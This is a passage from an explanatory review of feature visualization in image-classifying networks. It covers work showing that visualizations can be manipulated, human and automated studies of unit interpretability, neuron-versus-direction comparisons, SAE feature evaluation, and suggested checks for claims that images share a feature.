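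Their second method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term that stays at zero until the activation passes the highest value they had seen for photographs. Above that value, the term dominates and steers the search towards an image they chose. In one middle layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

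Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company using such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, though they don't know whether this will ever be realistic. An auditor who also looked at the photographs that activate the feather unit most would probably notice a problem, because they would show feathers while the visualization showed a donut. But the researchers cite work showing that people can manipulate a unit's top photographs too.

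### Different paths through an unaltered network

A donut circuit has to be built deliberately, but training in general does little to constrain how a network responds to images very different from its training pictures. A photograph and a synthesized image can therefore activate the same unit through different units in earlier layers. In the altered network, photographs activated unit A via unit C, and synthesized images activated it via unit B.

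To find out whether something similar happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues ran photographs and last-layer visualizations through an unaltered InceptionV1. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were, using a rank correlation, and put the result on a scale:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_vis is the similarity between a class's photographs and its visualization, s_same is that between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is that between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

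Through the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. In these layers, the activations for a cat visualization and a cat photograph differed about as much as those for a pizza photograph and a cat photograph. The scores rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs.

That conclusion may be too strong. The measure compares all the activations in a layer, including many unrelated to the class. Photographs of cats share sofas, lighting and camera blur, and a visualization could omit all of these and still show what the cat unit responds to. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the unit, as Lappe and colleagues did for pliers and monkeys, would make the comparison fairer. The published test also covers only one network's class units, whereas claims about shared features usually concern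 units in middle layers. Still, the test shows that a visualization can activate the right class unit without producing the same activations in the early and middle layers as a photograph would.

### What the highest activation can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect visualization would let an analyst predict the activation for any other image. They assumed that the search finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, and that the analyst knows both images and both activations.

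One safe strategy is to always guess the midpoint. If activations range from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The main theorem shows that no strategy can guarantee a smaller error if the analyst knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, even a trained one. For every unit, there is another with the same two images and activations for which the analyst's prediction is off by at least half the range on some input. The analyst also can't reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

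Knowing that the unit is a simple weighted sum doesn't help unless the image has only one pixel value. Suppose two units respond to a V-shaped outline v and to whiskers w, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

first unit = 0.9v + 0.1w
second unit = 0.1v + 0.9w.

Both units reach their maximum of 1 with a full V and full whiskers, and their minimum of 0 with neither, so their visualizations are identical. On a bare V, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. An analyst who saw only the visualizations couldn't tell which unit detects Vs.

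The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the image can be anything, including noise that no camera would record, and the analyst has no other evidence. It doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead people about photographs. If an analyst knows that a unit's activation can change only slowly as the image changes, they can use a visualization to make a rough prediction that is guaranteed to hold. Experiments are needed to find out how well visualizations work in practice.

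### Can people predict what activates a unit?

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether visualizations help people predict how covering part of a picture affects a unit's activation. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit of InceptionV1. They then saw two copies of a photograph that activated the unit strongly, each with a square patch over a different region, and chose the copy that activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

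The study recruited 323 online workers, and the two lead researchers also took the test as experts. Different groups of workers saw different kinds of reference image.

| Reference images | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
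| None | 60% | 62% |

People did better than guessing even without reference images, perhaps because they assumed covering the main object would matter most. Visualizations raised accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, no more than ordinary photographs. Supporters of visualization had expected more, because a synthesized image is supposed to isolate the part that matters.

Later experiments used an easier task. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The study tested whether larger networks have more interpretable units. One reason to expect this is that a network with more neurons has less need for superposition, which means storing several features on each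 neuron.

Researchers compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, trained on collections of up to 400 million pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, but only about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better with larger networks or larger training collections, and they did slightly worse with two of the newest designs than with InceptionV1, the oldest. Visualizations helped less than photographs for every network on which the researchers tested both.

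The 80% figure came from the photographs with the most extreme activations. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, where only about 1% of pictures activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply, and was close to guessing when people used visualizations. People had learned to recognize the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, but this did little to help them predict its response to most others.

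Low scores don't prove that a unit lacks a single meaning. In the 2021 experiment, workers took about 7 seconds per answer when they saw visualizations. Cammarata took years to notice the V in the cat and car images, so an online worker could easily miss it.

### Scoring units without people

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two pictures look to people.

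For each new photograph q, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating reference pictures minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, strong) − s(q, weak).

If the photograph that activates the unit strongly has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, its Δ is 0.30. If the other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, its Δ is −0.10. The first Δ is larger, so the program favours the correct photograph. It converts the gap of 0.40 between the two Δs into a probability of choosing correctly, then averages this probability over 20 pairs of photographs to get the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

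The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units, and noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to pick units from two networks that they expected to be especially easy or hard, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because the researchers made their predictions before the test.

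They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, and the same pattern appeared during training.

However, the score mainly measures whether a unit's top pictures look alike. A unit that responded to any V, whether on a cat, a pool table or a bullet train, might score poorly even though the pictures share a clear property. A unit that responded to two spurious features could score well if both always appeared in similar scenes. The score is therefore least informative when a feature links pictures that look different, which is when sharing is hardest to spot.

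### Comparing neurons with directions

All three of those studies tested individual units. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compared neurons with directions. The researchers took 80 neurons from a ResNet-50 and, for each one, collected the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which rewrites the layer's activations for these photographs as sums of a few shared directions. For each neuron, they chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

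The study recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed results from 138, 133 and 122 of them. Participants again had to choose the photograph that matched the strongly activating references. They did significantly better with directions than with neurons in every experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

The second experiment tried to correct a flaw in the task. If all the strongly activating pictures show monkeys and the others don't, a participant can choose the monkey without working out what the unit detects. The researchers therefore looked for weakly activating pictures from the same or related classes. Directions still had an advantage, although the researchers say this control only partly worked.

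They also set each feature to zero and measured how far the logit fell. Removing a direction usually lowered the logit more than removing a neuron. Some of this difference is expected, because a direction combines many neurons and removing it can take away more of the layer's activity. Removing random directions of the same strength would have shown how much of the difference this explains.

The researchers claim less than their title might suggest. They say the task measures how visually coherent a set of pictures is, and that grouping them correctly doesn't require understanding why they belong together. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since published a revised version in a journal, titled *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

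Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) gave people a harder test in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, asking them to predict where in a new picture an SAE feature would be active. Features from networks trained without labels, and from large general-purpose networks, were consistently harder to interpret than features from networks trained with labels. As in 2023, newer kinds of network didn't have more interpretable features.

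In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one model caption each patch of the pictures that activated an SAE feature. A separate language model guessed what the feature detects, then used its guess to predict the feature's activation on patches of other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero.

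The prediction score and other common measures often disagreed across 27 combinations of SAE, network and picture collection. The combination with the best prediction score, 0.43, had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, close to the worst. The combination with the best monosemanticity score, 0.106, had a prediction score of only 0.16. A claim that one kind of feature is more interpretable than another can therefore depend on the measure. The prediction score needs more validation, since the study compared it with the answers of only 16 people about two features. The captions may also leave out whatever the feature detects.

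### Checks for a claim that two pictures share a feature

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody should rely on it alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves wrote in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is useful, but recommend using it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always with other methods.

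This is a good defence of the work on curve detectors, which combined visualizations with several independent tests. It is a weaker defence of claims that rest only on visualizations and the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, because both show the feature only at its most active. Four further checks would make a claim that different images activate the same feature much more credible.

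The first is to look at pictures from the whole range of activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of 100 pictures of cats and 3 on each of 5,000 pictures of other things. The top 100 pictures would all show cats, but the other pictures would account for 94% of the total activation. *Curve Detectors* (2020) sorted pictures at different activation levels. Those with weaker activations often showed edges and angles, which the researchers considered a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. Weak activations on unrelated things would have been evidence of a second function.

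An analyst should also vary one attribute at a time. A bare V distinguishes the two units above that have identical visualizations, because it changes the outline without changing the whiskers. To test the curve detectors, the researchers drew curves with different radii, colours and textures, and found that the neurons responded across a wide range of these changes.

Intervening on the feature shows whether the label depends on it. In the altered InceptionV1, setting unit A to zero would lower the logit for "feather" on photographs of feathers and have no effect on photographs of donuts, whatever the visualization looked like. The analyst should compare this effect with the effect of removing another feature that is equally active, and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

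Finally, the analyst should write a description of what the feature detects and use it to predict activations on new pictures. The pictures should cover the whole activation range and include near misses, such as a cat's face with a rounded outline. The predictions also have to beat a simple strategy. In the 2021 experiment, people without any information about the unit were right 60% of the time, so 67 correct answers out of 100 could easily be luck. The same success rate over 400 answers would be hard to explain by luck.

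*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents an AI agent that proposes an attribute a classifier might rely on, tests the idea on images, and revises it when the results don't fit. The researchers tested the agent on 130 models into which they had built 18 kinds of known dependency. Such models let researchers check an explanation against the right answer, which is rarely available for an ordinary classifier.
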